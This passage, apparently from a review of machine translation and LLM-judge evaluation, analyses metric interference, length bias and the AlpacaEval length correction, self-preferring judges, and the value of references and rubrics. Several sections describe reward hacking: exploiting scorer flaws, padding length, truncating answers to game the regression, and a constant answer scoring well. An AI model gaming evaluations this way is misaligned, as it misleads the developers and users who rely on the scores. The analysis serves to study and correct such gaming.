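Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan's training may explain the 2025 discrepancy. Its developers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several translations and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They scored translations with XCOMET-XXL and with GEMBA, a set of prompts for LLM judges, run on DeepSeek V3. WMT's automatic ranking combined five scorers, and three were closely related to the ones used in training: a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA prompts on two other models. Other systems also dropped when people rated them, and at least some of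 those had used metrics in training or reranking.

The Egyptian Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and reference-free metrics usually have no information about which variety the task requires. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, both LLM judges, whose prompts named the target language, scored GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above Shy-hunyuan. The three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan well ahead, and it also came out ahead in the average.

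The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) uses XCOMET-XXL scores to compare Hunyuan models with their rivals. If the Hunyuan models had the same training as the WMT entry, this comparison also favours them.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same or related metrics to both build and evaluate a system. They had one model translate WMT's 2023 English-to-Chinese test, first in the ordinary way and then repeatedly using MBR over 20 candidates, with a different metric each time.

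| Metric used for MBR | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped to select. Selecting translations by COMET also raised their CometKiwi score but lowered their chrF score by 3.5 points. The same happened with LLM judges. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting by the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

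The lower chrF scores don't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalises good translations with unusual wording, and people in earlier studies had preferred MBR output. But Pombal and colleagues found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024. Interference was milder when they used metrics only to select training data. Each metric was still biased towards the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored models trained on selected data above those trained on random data.

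A simple calculation shows why a related metric is a poor check. Suppose that the scores and true quality of the candidates follow normal distributions and have a correlation of $r$. If $e_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, choosing the best-scoring candidate raises the score and the quality, in standard deviations, by

$$\Delta_{\text{score}}=e_N,\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=r\,e_N$$

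With 20 candidates, $e_N$ is 1.87, so a second metric rises by 1.87 times its correlation with the first. In the table below, both metrics have a correlation of 0.3 with quality.

| Measure | Average rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Metric used to choose | 1.87 |
| Second metric, correlated at 0.75 with the first | 1.40 |
| Second metric with unrelated errors | 0.17 |
| True quality | 0.56 |

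The metric with unrelated errors rises by 0.17 because it detects only the real improvement. The related metric is just as accurate in ordinary use but rises eight times as much because it shares the errors that determined the choice. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT across different texts. The correlation may be lower among translations of the same text, which would make the problem smaller.

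Training on a metric can do more damage than choosing among ordinary candidates, because the system can learn to produce text unlike the metric's training data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested COMET on such text in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. One system's Russian translations scored 0.853 on average. When the researchers replaced them with the system's Ukrainian translations, the score fell only to 0.797. Translations into Chinese, a more distant language, scored 0.536, and random but fluent Russian sentences scored 0.463. A system trained only on COMET might therefore lose little by translating into a close relative of the right language. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents similar gaps in MetricX and links them to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the scorer to earn a higher reward.

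### Attempts to correct the scores

Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET scores a system would have received if nobody had used COMET to build it. It trains a statistical model to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations selected without COMET. The model then predicts new scores for the affected system.

The researchers tested this on comparisons between Tower and other systems at WMT 2024. MintAdjust and unadjusted COMET both had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828. Against only the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. The other learned metrics scored about 0.65, so switching to one of them would have slightly reduced accuracy. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.866 over all rivals, but the researchers found it by trying many versions on the same data.

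Developers can also choose candidates with several metrics, so that no single metric's errors determine the choice. According to Pombal and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues found that this improved agreement with human judgments. Combining metrics works less well as a defence for evaluators, as happened with WMT's five combined scorers in 2025, because learned metrics tend to make the same errors.

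Developers can still improve translations by tuning on metrics. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* used a reference-free metric in place of human preferences when training a translation model, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. However, the metric's own score can't show how much they improved.

### Length and the anchor

Chat developers use the same methods. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that people who build reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, can learn much from evaluation metrics. In the paper's test on difficult pairs of translations, the 2022 version of the translation metric CometKiwi did about as well as the best language models in German and better than them in Chinese.

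AlpacaEval's March 2024 leaderboard includes entries labelled "best-of-16", meaning the system generated 16 answers and submitted the one a scorer rated highest. This raised the win rate of one system, Samba-CoE, from 21.8% to 27.0%. The leaderboard doesn't show whether people would have noticed any improvement.

The judge's preference for long answers was easier to exploit. It depends on an answer's length relative to the anchor's. GPT-4 Turbo, the anchor, won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. AlpacaEval's developers had originally not corrected for length because people showed a similar bias in their data. But a bias that does little harm in ordinary answers can matter a great deal once model developers optimise for it.

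*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, anchor $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$q=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

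Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, and sd is the standard deviation of their length differences. The tanh function makes each extra sentence count for less as the length gap grows. The term $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the anchor. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the anchor's.

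Suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi$ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The length term is then 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 56%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 38%, so the model is predicted to lose to the anchor more often than it wins.

Length control changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the anchor's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A long-winded best-of-16 entry built on a Mistral model had led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, but trailed it by 30.0% to 40.4% after the correction. Correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

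The correction is incomplete. Asking for more or less detail still moved Claude 2.1's score between 18.2% and 30.3%, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's score between 23% and 29% by changing its length instructions. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. For the same reason, the correction can remove credit that a long answer deserves. If a model writes more on the questions it answers best, the regression may attribute part of its quality to length.

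Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The regression treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

Controlling for length doesn't correct the judge's other weaknesses. Giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt has achieved a high win rate on automatic preference benchmarks.

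### Judges that favour their own family

Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which LLM judges tended to favour answers from their own model family. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* includes a small test of this, in which three models judged the same answers. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
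| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Some judges give every model higher win rates, so a judge's effect on its own win rate has to be compared with its effect on other models' win rates. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Claude lowered the other three models' win rates by 5.6 points on average but raised its own by 2.9. Mistral raised the others by 6.9 and its own by 12.8. Each therefore gained about 6 to 9 points from judging itself. However, GPT-4 Turbo may favour the two older OpenAI models, which would bias the baseline.

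With Mistral as judge, its gap behind Claude shrank from 7.7 points to 2. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but a bias of this size could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

How a judge's bias affects a benchmark depends on which model it favours. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and anchor, so bias towards the anchor lowers every other model's win rate but may not change their order. Bias towards a competing model, or towards one trained on the judge's answers, changes the order. The same risk arises when a judge selects outputs, as in Wu and colleagues' WMT entry, where Gemini 3.5 Flash made the final choice between one of its own translations and one by GPT-5.4.

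### Which benchmarks would catch a tuned model?

WMT exposed Tower and Shy-hunyuan because it has people rate new translations of new texts every year. It could still miss some cases because, until 2025, the automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all main entries except obviously broken ones. The new ratings also help test new scorers. For example, *Hy-MT3* (2026) checked its LLM-based scorer against the 2026 human ratings in eight translation directions.

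Preference benchmarks differ in whether people ever see a new model's answers.

| Benchmark | Who scores a new model | Do people check that model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public voters | Yes |
| GDPval with human grading | Professionals | Yes |
| GDPval with the automated grader | GPT-5 | No |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo | Only if it also enters the Arena |
| Arena-Hard | An LLM judge | Only if it also enters the Arena |
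| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Only if it also enters the Arena |

Human scoring prevents a model from winning by exploiting errors that only an automatic judge would make. Developers can still tune models to please Arena voters, who may reward style over accuracy.

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated their judge against 20,000 human annotations. But those annotations can't show how reliably the judge scores a later model tuned to it.

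A high correlation with the Arena doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models exactly as the Arena does, except that one tuned model has jumped from 14th place to first. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.98.

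## Should references be dropped, or shown to the judge?

An evaluator who doubts a reference can score outputs without it, or show it to a judge who decides how far to rely on it. The case for dropping references is that they contain errors and reflect one person's style, and that a similarity metric penalises outputs that improve on them. A reference-free metric avoids these problems and the cost of references. But it has to assess outputs without an example of a good one, and it may fail on the same inputs as the systems it scores.

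### The output a metric scores highest

Deutsch and colleagues set out the main argument against dropping references in 2022. A reference-free metric gives every possible output $y$ for an input $x$ a score $f(x,y)$, so some output must score highest:

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y f(x,y)$$

Searching for $y^*$, the output the metric scores highest, is a way of generating text, so the metric in effect treats another model's output as the best one. A system that produces $y^*$ gets the top score, and a person who writes something better can't score higher. Developers can also search for $y^*$ by reranking candidates, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that do this.

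A similarity metric also has a top-scoring output, the reference. Neither kind of metric can score an output higher than its own optimum, even when the output is better. But a reference has the advantage of coming from someone outside the contest, and a system has no access to it during the test. That matters most when the metric and the systems lack the same knowledge.

### The WMT 2025 evaluation task

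*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic scorers in 16 language pairs, 14 of which had human references. Its subtitle ends "References Still Help". The table gives averages over those 14 pairs. The system score is soft pairwise accuracy. The segment score is how often a scorer ranks two translations of the same segment in the same order as people do, counting ties.

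| Scorer | Reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |

References weren't necessary for ranking whole systems. GPT-4.1 without references did as well as TASER with them, though TASER prompts a different model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On single segments, the older reference-based metrics YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore came first, and GPT-4.1 did no better than a control metric that reads only the translation (0.494).

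The organisers hadn't expected the old metrics to do so well. They note that the 2025 texts were deliberately hard, the segments were long and few, and the languages varied more than before, but they don't settle on an explanation.

The pairs of related scorers give a better idea of what a reference adds. In all three pairs, the version with references did better, but the TASER comparison is misleading. The organisers supplied no references for Italian and Maasai, yet the version of TASER labelled as using references still beat the other on those languages, by 0.028 on systems and 0.035 on segments. Some other difference between the two versions probably produced much of the lead.

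Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test using mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which developers are unlikely to have tuned to metrics. Reference-based MetricX's lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.002. This supports Deutsch and colleagues' argument, because it suggests the reference had helped mainly by making the metric harder to exploit. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because COMET's lead over CometKiwi grew from 0.183 to 0.219.

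The case for dropping references is strongest in translation, where a judge can check the output against the source. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then tested LLM judges on the same task. They measured agreement using F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its marks that are correct. A judge that merged the reports of three models scored 52.1, compared with 45.5 for one expert against another, at about a twentieth of the cost. But it was less accurate than the experts at choosing the better of two translations (69.3% against 75.3%).

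### People who see a reference

Showing a reference to a human judge may change the verdict. Fomicheva and Specia tested this in 2016 by having different groups rate the same translations beside different references. Ratings depended on the reference shown, and raters favoured translations that resembled it. A human evaluation that shows references may therefore have some of the same bias as BLEU.

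Ma, Graham and colleagues retested this in 2017. They questioned the earlier statistical analysis, collected new ratings from crowd workers with quality checks, and found no significant evidence of reference bias. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite this study for evidence that poor references make annotators more biased. Both findings can be true if good references cause little bias and bad ones cause more.

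In 2020, WMT's crowd workers, who saw no source text, ranked one human translation last. Reference bias may have contributed to this, along with the workers' lack of expertise.

A rater who has the source can notice that the reference is wrong and overrule it. LLM judges may be poor at this. When Huang and colleagues (2024) varied what LLM judges saw, references made their ratings of translations more accurate, but adding the source sometimes made the ratings less accurate. References can therefore make a judge more accurate on average while also making it dependent on them, and average accuracy won't reveal that dependence as long as most references are good.

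### Human answers in the judge's prompt

Chat evaluation usually has no source text to check the response against, so a reference can add more information. Lyu and colleagues tested this for HREF by putting a human-written answer in the judge's prompt. The annotators whose preferences were the standard never saw that answer, so it could not have biased them too.

Agreement with the annotators rose from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4, from 64.8% to 66.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 58.7% to 56.8% for the smallest judge, possibly because that model was too weak to use the extra text. One annotator agreed with the others 67.0% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

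The averages combine gains and losses on different tasks. These are some of the figures for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Without the human answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Writing new text | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
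| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Each task had only about 160 comparisons on average, so chance could explain a change of a few points. The results for the two GPT-4 judges help show which changes to trust. Both also improved on the first three tasks, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Neither improved on writing new text, and both improved on fact checking, so Llama's results on those two tasks may be flukes. On brainstorming, where one list of good ideas is little help in judging another, the human answer made almost no difference to either GPT-4 judge.

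Even simple word overlap with the human answer agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 did without a reference. HREF therefore uses whichever method agreed most often with annotators on each task, which raises overall agreement to 69.4%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Lyu and colleagues chose the methods and measured agreement on the same annotations.

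### Telling the judge how to use the reference

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that these prompts gave judges too little guidance. They tested 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references.

Two of the datasets come from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The paper's adversarial set pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't follow it. For example, the second answer may be a stronger model's response to a similar but different instruction.

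| Prompt | Source of the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | None | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | None | 73.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues' reference prompt | The judge itself | 73.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues' reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Choose the answer closer to the reference | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
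| Shi and colleagues' full reference prompt | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

The full prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. It raised accuracy by 6.8 points over the plain comparison. Of those points, 1.4 came from better reference-free instructions and 5.4 from the reference and the instructions for using it.

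Weak judges gained most from references written by GPT-4o. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without a reference and 87.6% with its own. The weaker judges seem to have benefited from knowledge that GPT-4o already had. Such references can still save money, because an expensive model can write one answer per prompt and a cheap model can then use it to judge every new system.

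The benefit also depends on the dataset. On MT-Bench, the full prompt scored 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for Lyu and colleagues' reference-free prompt. The gap was much larger on the adversarial set and on HREF's own data.

References also raised the judges' average agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that increase must come from better judgment, since accuracy rose too. But all the judges saw the same reference, so an error in it could mislead them all in the same way. Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence of a correct verdict when they share a reference.

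### Better references for strong judges, and wrong ones

A strong judge may still benefit from an answer better than its own. To test this, Shi and colleagues had an expert revise 23 of GPT-4o's references for the 319 adversarial pairs. The expert, one of the paper's co-authors, saw neither the candidate answers nor the human preferences.

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With 23 revised |
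|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The last step adds less than two points, or about five or six pairs. The researchers chose the 23 pairs from those GPT-4o had misjudged, so revising the references could hardly have lowered its score. The other three judges provide better evidence because the researchers didn't select the pairs by those judges' errors. Even so, judges given the same flawed reference probably make many of the same mistakes. The experiment shows that correcting bad references can help a strong judge, but it doesn't estimate how much a full set of human references would help on ordinary prompts.

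Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of judging whether an answer is correct. They collected human labels for more than 1,200 model responses and found that LLM judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges correct human-written references helped. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with machine-written references.

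A wrong reference is most dangerous on questions the judge can't answer correctly itself. A judge that can answer the question may detect the error, but one that can't has nothing to check the reference against. Having the judge write its own reference offers little protection, because that reference is most likely to be wrong on the same questions.

### Does the gain survive when the candidates are better?

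In most of these experiments, the reference was probably better than at least one of the candidates. GPT-4o's references, for example, often accompanied answers from much weaker models. But in a benchmark for leading models, both candidates may be better than a reference written a year earlier.

Shi and colleagues tried weaker references, with these results on four of the datasets.

| Author of the reference | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
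|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |

The weakest references raised the small judge's score by 2.1 points but the large one's by only 0.2. The paper's text suggests a larger gain for Llama because it uses a baseline of 80.3%, which matches Llama's score on the adversarial set alone. The right baseline is therefore 83.2%.

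These averages don't show what happens on the pairs where a candidate beats the reference. Suppose a reference raises accuracy by 6 points when it is better than both candidates and lowers it by 6 points when it isn't. Average accuracy then rises by 3.6 points if the reference is better than both candidates in 80% of pairs, but falls by 3.6 points if that is true in only 20%. So a prompt that helped when the benchmark was new could become harmful as models improved, even if the judge and the references stayed the same.

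The instruction to discourage material beyond the reference makes this more likely. It suits a dataset where extra material is usually padding, but if the reference leaves out an important warning, a judge that follows it will penalise an answer that includes the warning.

In Lyu and colleagues' data, human-written answers improved most LLM judges' agreement with people, even though the judges strongly preferred models' answers. These results give some reason for optimism, but the judges' preference doesn't show that the models' answers were better.

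The other result comes from WMT, where Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the human reference ranked first with three in which it ranked much lower. System-level accuracy was about 0.15 lower in the second group for both BLEU and chrF. TASER with references lost no more than 0.03, since it is not among the ten scorers with the largest drops. Several small reference-free LLM judges were more accurate in the second group, by up to 0.20. A capable LLM judge therefore seems to depend less on the reference than a similarity metric does, although the groups also differ in language and TASER may have made little use of the references.

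A direct test would measure the judge's accuracy with and without the reference on pairs where people rate at least one candidate above it. Neither Shi and colleagues' averages nor the WMT comparison provides this test, so they leave the question open.

### References as a training signal

Developers can also use references to train models, usually by having the model imitate them. A reference can instead help score the model's own attempts. BLEUBERI, by Chang and colleagues (2025), selects instructions that the model handles badly, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers for overlapping with a reference, as measured by BLEU. The resulting models were competitive with models trained with a learned reward model, and human evaluators rated the two kinds about equally.

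This makes sense because, during training, the score has to separate better from worse attempts by a model that still makes many mistakes. Word overlap can do that even if it can't rank excellent answers. For the same reason, BLEU was better at comparing translation systems of widely varying quality than at comparing the best ones.

Shi and colleagues used a reference-guided judge instead. They spent about $40 to generate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions, then trained two small models to imitate them. Each model then wrote five answers per instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. Finally, they trained each model to prefer its best answer to its worst. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval (AE) and scores on Arena-Hard (AH).

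| Training | Llama 3 8B, AE | Llama, AH | Qwen 2.5 7B, AE | Qwen, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then word overlap (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement after imitation came from self-judging, which worked even without references. Adding references brought another 2 to 6 points, though the smallest gain, Qwen's on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. References clearly helped both models on coding and mathematics, but helped Qwen less on creative tasks.

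ROUGE did much worse than the reward model here, while BLEUBERI reported near equality for BLEU. The training methods differ, and imitation may also have brought the answers from Shi and colleagues' models so close to the references that overlap no longer distinguished one answer from another well.

Using weaker references from GPT-4o mini raised Llama's score by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The size of the gap suggests that one benchmark rewards something the other doesn't. LLM judges produced both scores, so we can't tell from them how much of either gain people would notice.

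The trained models also remained well below DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The experiment therefore shows that references can help a weaker model catch up, but not whether the method still works once a model can write better answers than its references.

### Rules that name the failure

The Last Translation Benchmark judges translations by rules written for each input instead of by their resemblance to a reference. Between May and September 2026, contributors collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages and wrote the rules after seeing the mistakes of up to ten models. The benchmark accepted an example only if all but two of the models failed at least one rule and the contributor's own translation passed them all. A second person fluent in the languages checked that the example was fair and the errors were significant.

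A rule gives the judge information that the translator didn't have. An LLM that doesn't realise the two nurses in the earlier example are men will probably miss the same error when it judges someone else's translation, but it can easily check for a feminine noun when given a rule about it.

The table shows results for the 911 text examples that Zouhar and colleagues selected for evaluation. Gemma 4 checked the rules and also acted as an ordinary judge without them. Human annotators rated a smaller sample from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

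| Translation | Passes all rules | Ordinary judge | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

As an ordinary judge, Gemma scored its own translations above all the others in this table, including the human ones. With the rules, it ranked the translations almost as people did. Across the seven translations that people rated, rankings based on the rules had an average tau of 0.905 with the human ranking, equivalent to one reversed pair out of 21. Ordinary LLM judges averaged 0.35, and automatic metrics averaged 0.16.

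The design exaggerates the human lead, because an example qualified only if its human translation passed, and the people who wrote the translations also wrote the rules. But annotators who hadn't seen the rules still rated the human translations highest. Models that contributors never saw also did badly, with GPT-5.6 Luna passing 21.0%.

In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed models the rules before they translated. The average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, so the models could usually produce a good translation once they knew the difficulty. The reference-based version of MetricX rose from 78.2 to 85.4 on a 100-point scale, while the reference-free version fell from 81.7 to 79.7. The same people wrote the rules and the references, so shared wording may have raised the reference-based score. Still, the reference-free version scored translations lower after most of the known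 errors were gone, which is the kind of failure to expect when a metric misses the same problems as the systems it scores.

The rules don't cover errors outside the chosen difficulty, including any new kinds that future models make. The inputs also aren't typical. One must be translated into German without vowels, so Gemini's 44% pass rate doesn't mean it fails more than half of ordinary translations. The rules also reflect each contributor's view of what matters. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators may have seen some difficulties differently, since the gap between human and machine translations widened once the annotators read the rules.

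### Rubrics for preference judges

A rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, can serve a similar purpose to a reference in preference evaluation. Zeng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could write criteria for each instruction and then use them to choose between two answers.

| GPT-4's instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 77.2% |
| General rules | 83.7% |
| General rules and its own criteria | 84.2% |
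| General rules and its own reference | 85.2% |
| General rules, its own criteria and its own reference | 85.4% |

General rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction first, brought most of the gain. Criteria that GPT-4 wrote for each instruction added only half a point.

The translation benchmark shows a similar limit. When models wrote their own rules before translating, their pass rate rose only from 7.3% to 13.0%, compared with 89.8% with the contributors' rules. A model that overlooks a difficulty is unlikely to write a rule about it. The most useful rubrics will therefore come from someone who knows something the judge doesn't, such as an expert who has seen how models fail at the task.

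Evaluators can also derive a rubric from a reference answer, and Shi and colleagues cite recent work that trains models with such rubrics. A rubric can allow answers to be worded differently from the reference, but it may still turn an arbitrary choice or a mistake in the reference into a requirement, so someone has to decide which features of the reference any good answer would share.

Two poems about tacos can both meet every requirement in a sound rubric, and people may still clearly prefer one. The evaluator must then call a tie or ask a judge for an overall preference, which may depend on qualities the rubric doesn't mention.

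## How should a win rate against a reference be designed and reported?

A benchmark that asks a judge for an overall preference usually reports the result as one percentage. That percentage depends on the opponent, the judge, the prompts, the order of the answers and how ties are counted, so two win rates are comparable only if all of these match. Translation researchers had a similar problem with BLEU, whose scores depended on settings that many papers left out.

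### Scores that nobody could compare

BLEU counts matching words, so the text must first be split into words, and researchers did this in different ways. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions after preparing the text in several common ways. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about 1 point and reached 1.8 in German-to-English, and many papers claimed improvements no larger than that.

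Other details mattered even more. The same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. WMT's 2014 English-to-German test existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many papers didn't specify which they used. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't tell exactly how BLEU had been computed in four of them, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

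Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the reference, so users can't alter it, and splits all text the same way. It also prints a short line recording the settings, such as the test set, the number of references and the program's version.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, audited 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Nearly all of them (98.8%) reported BLEU, and 74.3% reported no other metric and no human evaluation. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in that decade, but 89% of these appeared in none of the audited papers except those that introduced them. The share of papers that tested for statistical significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work, often without knowing whether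 the settings matched.

Marie and colleagues showed that a large gap in scores isn't enough to establish a reliable difference. They replaced one sentence of a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. A significance test found no reliable difference between the two versions. The test repeatedly draws random samples of the sentences, and more than a third of the samples don't include the faulty one.

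They recommended using a better metric or human raters, testing significance, not copying scores from other papers, and comparing methods only when the systems had used the same data. These figures are now dated, and WMT's reporting is much more thorough. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues released the outputs, references and human judgments, reported the SacreBLEU settings, and used significance tests to group the systems. That doesn't show that ordinary papers have improved as much.

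### The same lessons for multilingual chat

Kreutzer and colleagues applied these practices to multilingual language models. Benchmark developers often machine-translate English prompts, so the researchers tested whether translation affects the result. They took 250 human-written prompts in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows Aya's lead, which is its share of wins minus Gemma's.

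| Translator | Arabic | Chinese | English | Portuguese | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 0.71 | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Google Translate | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Command A | 0.74 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| NLLB | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

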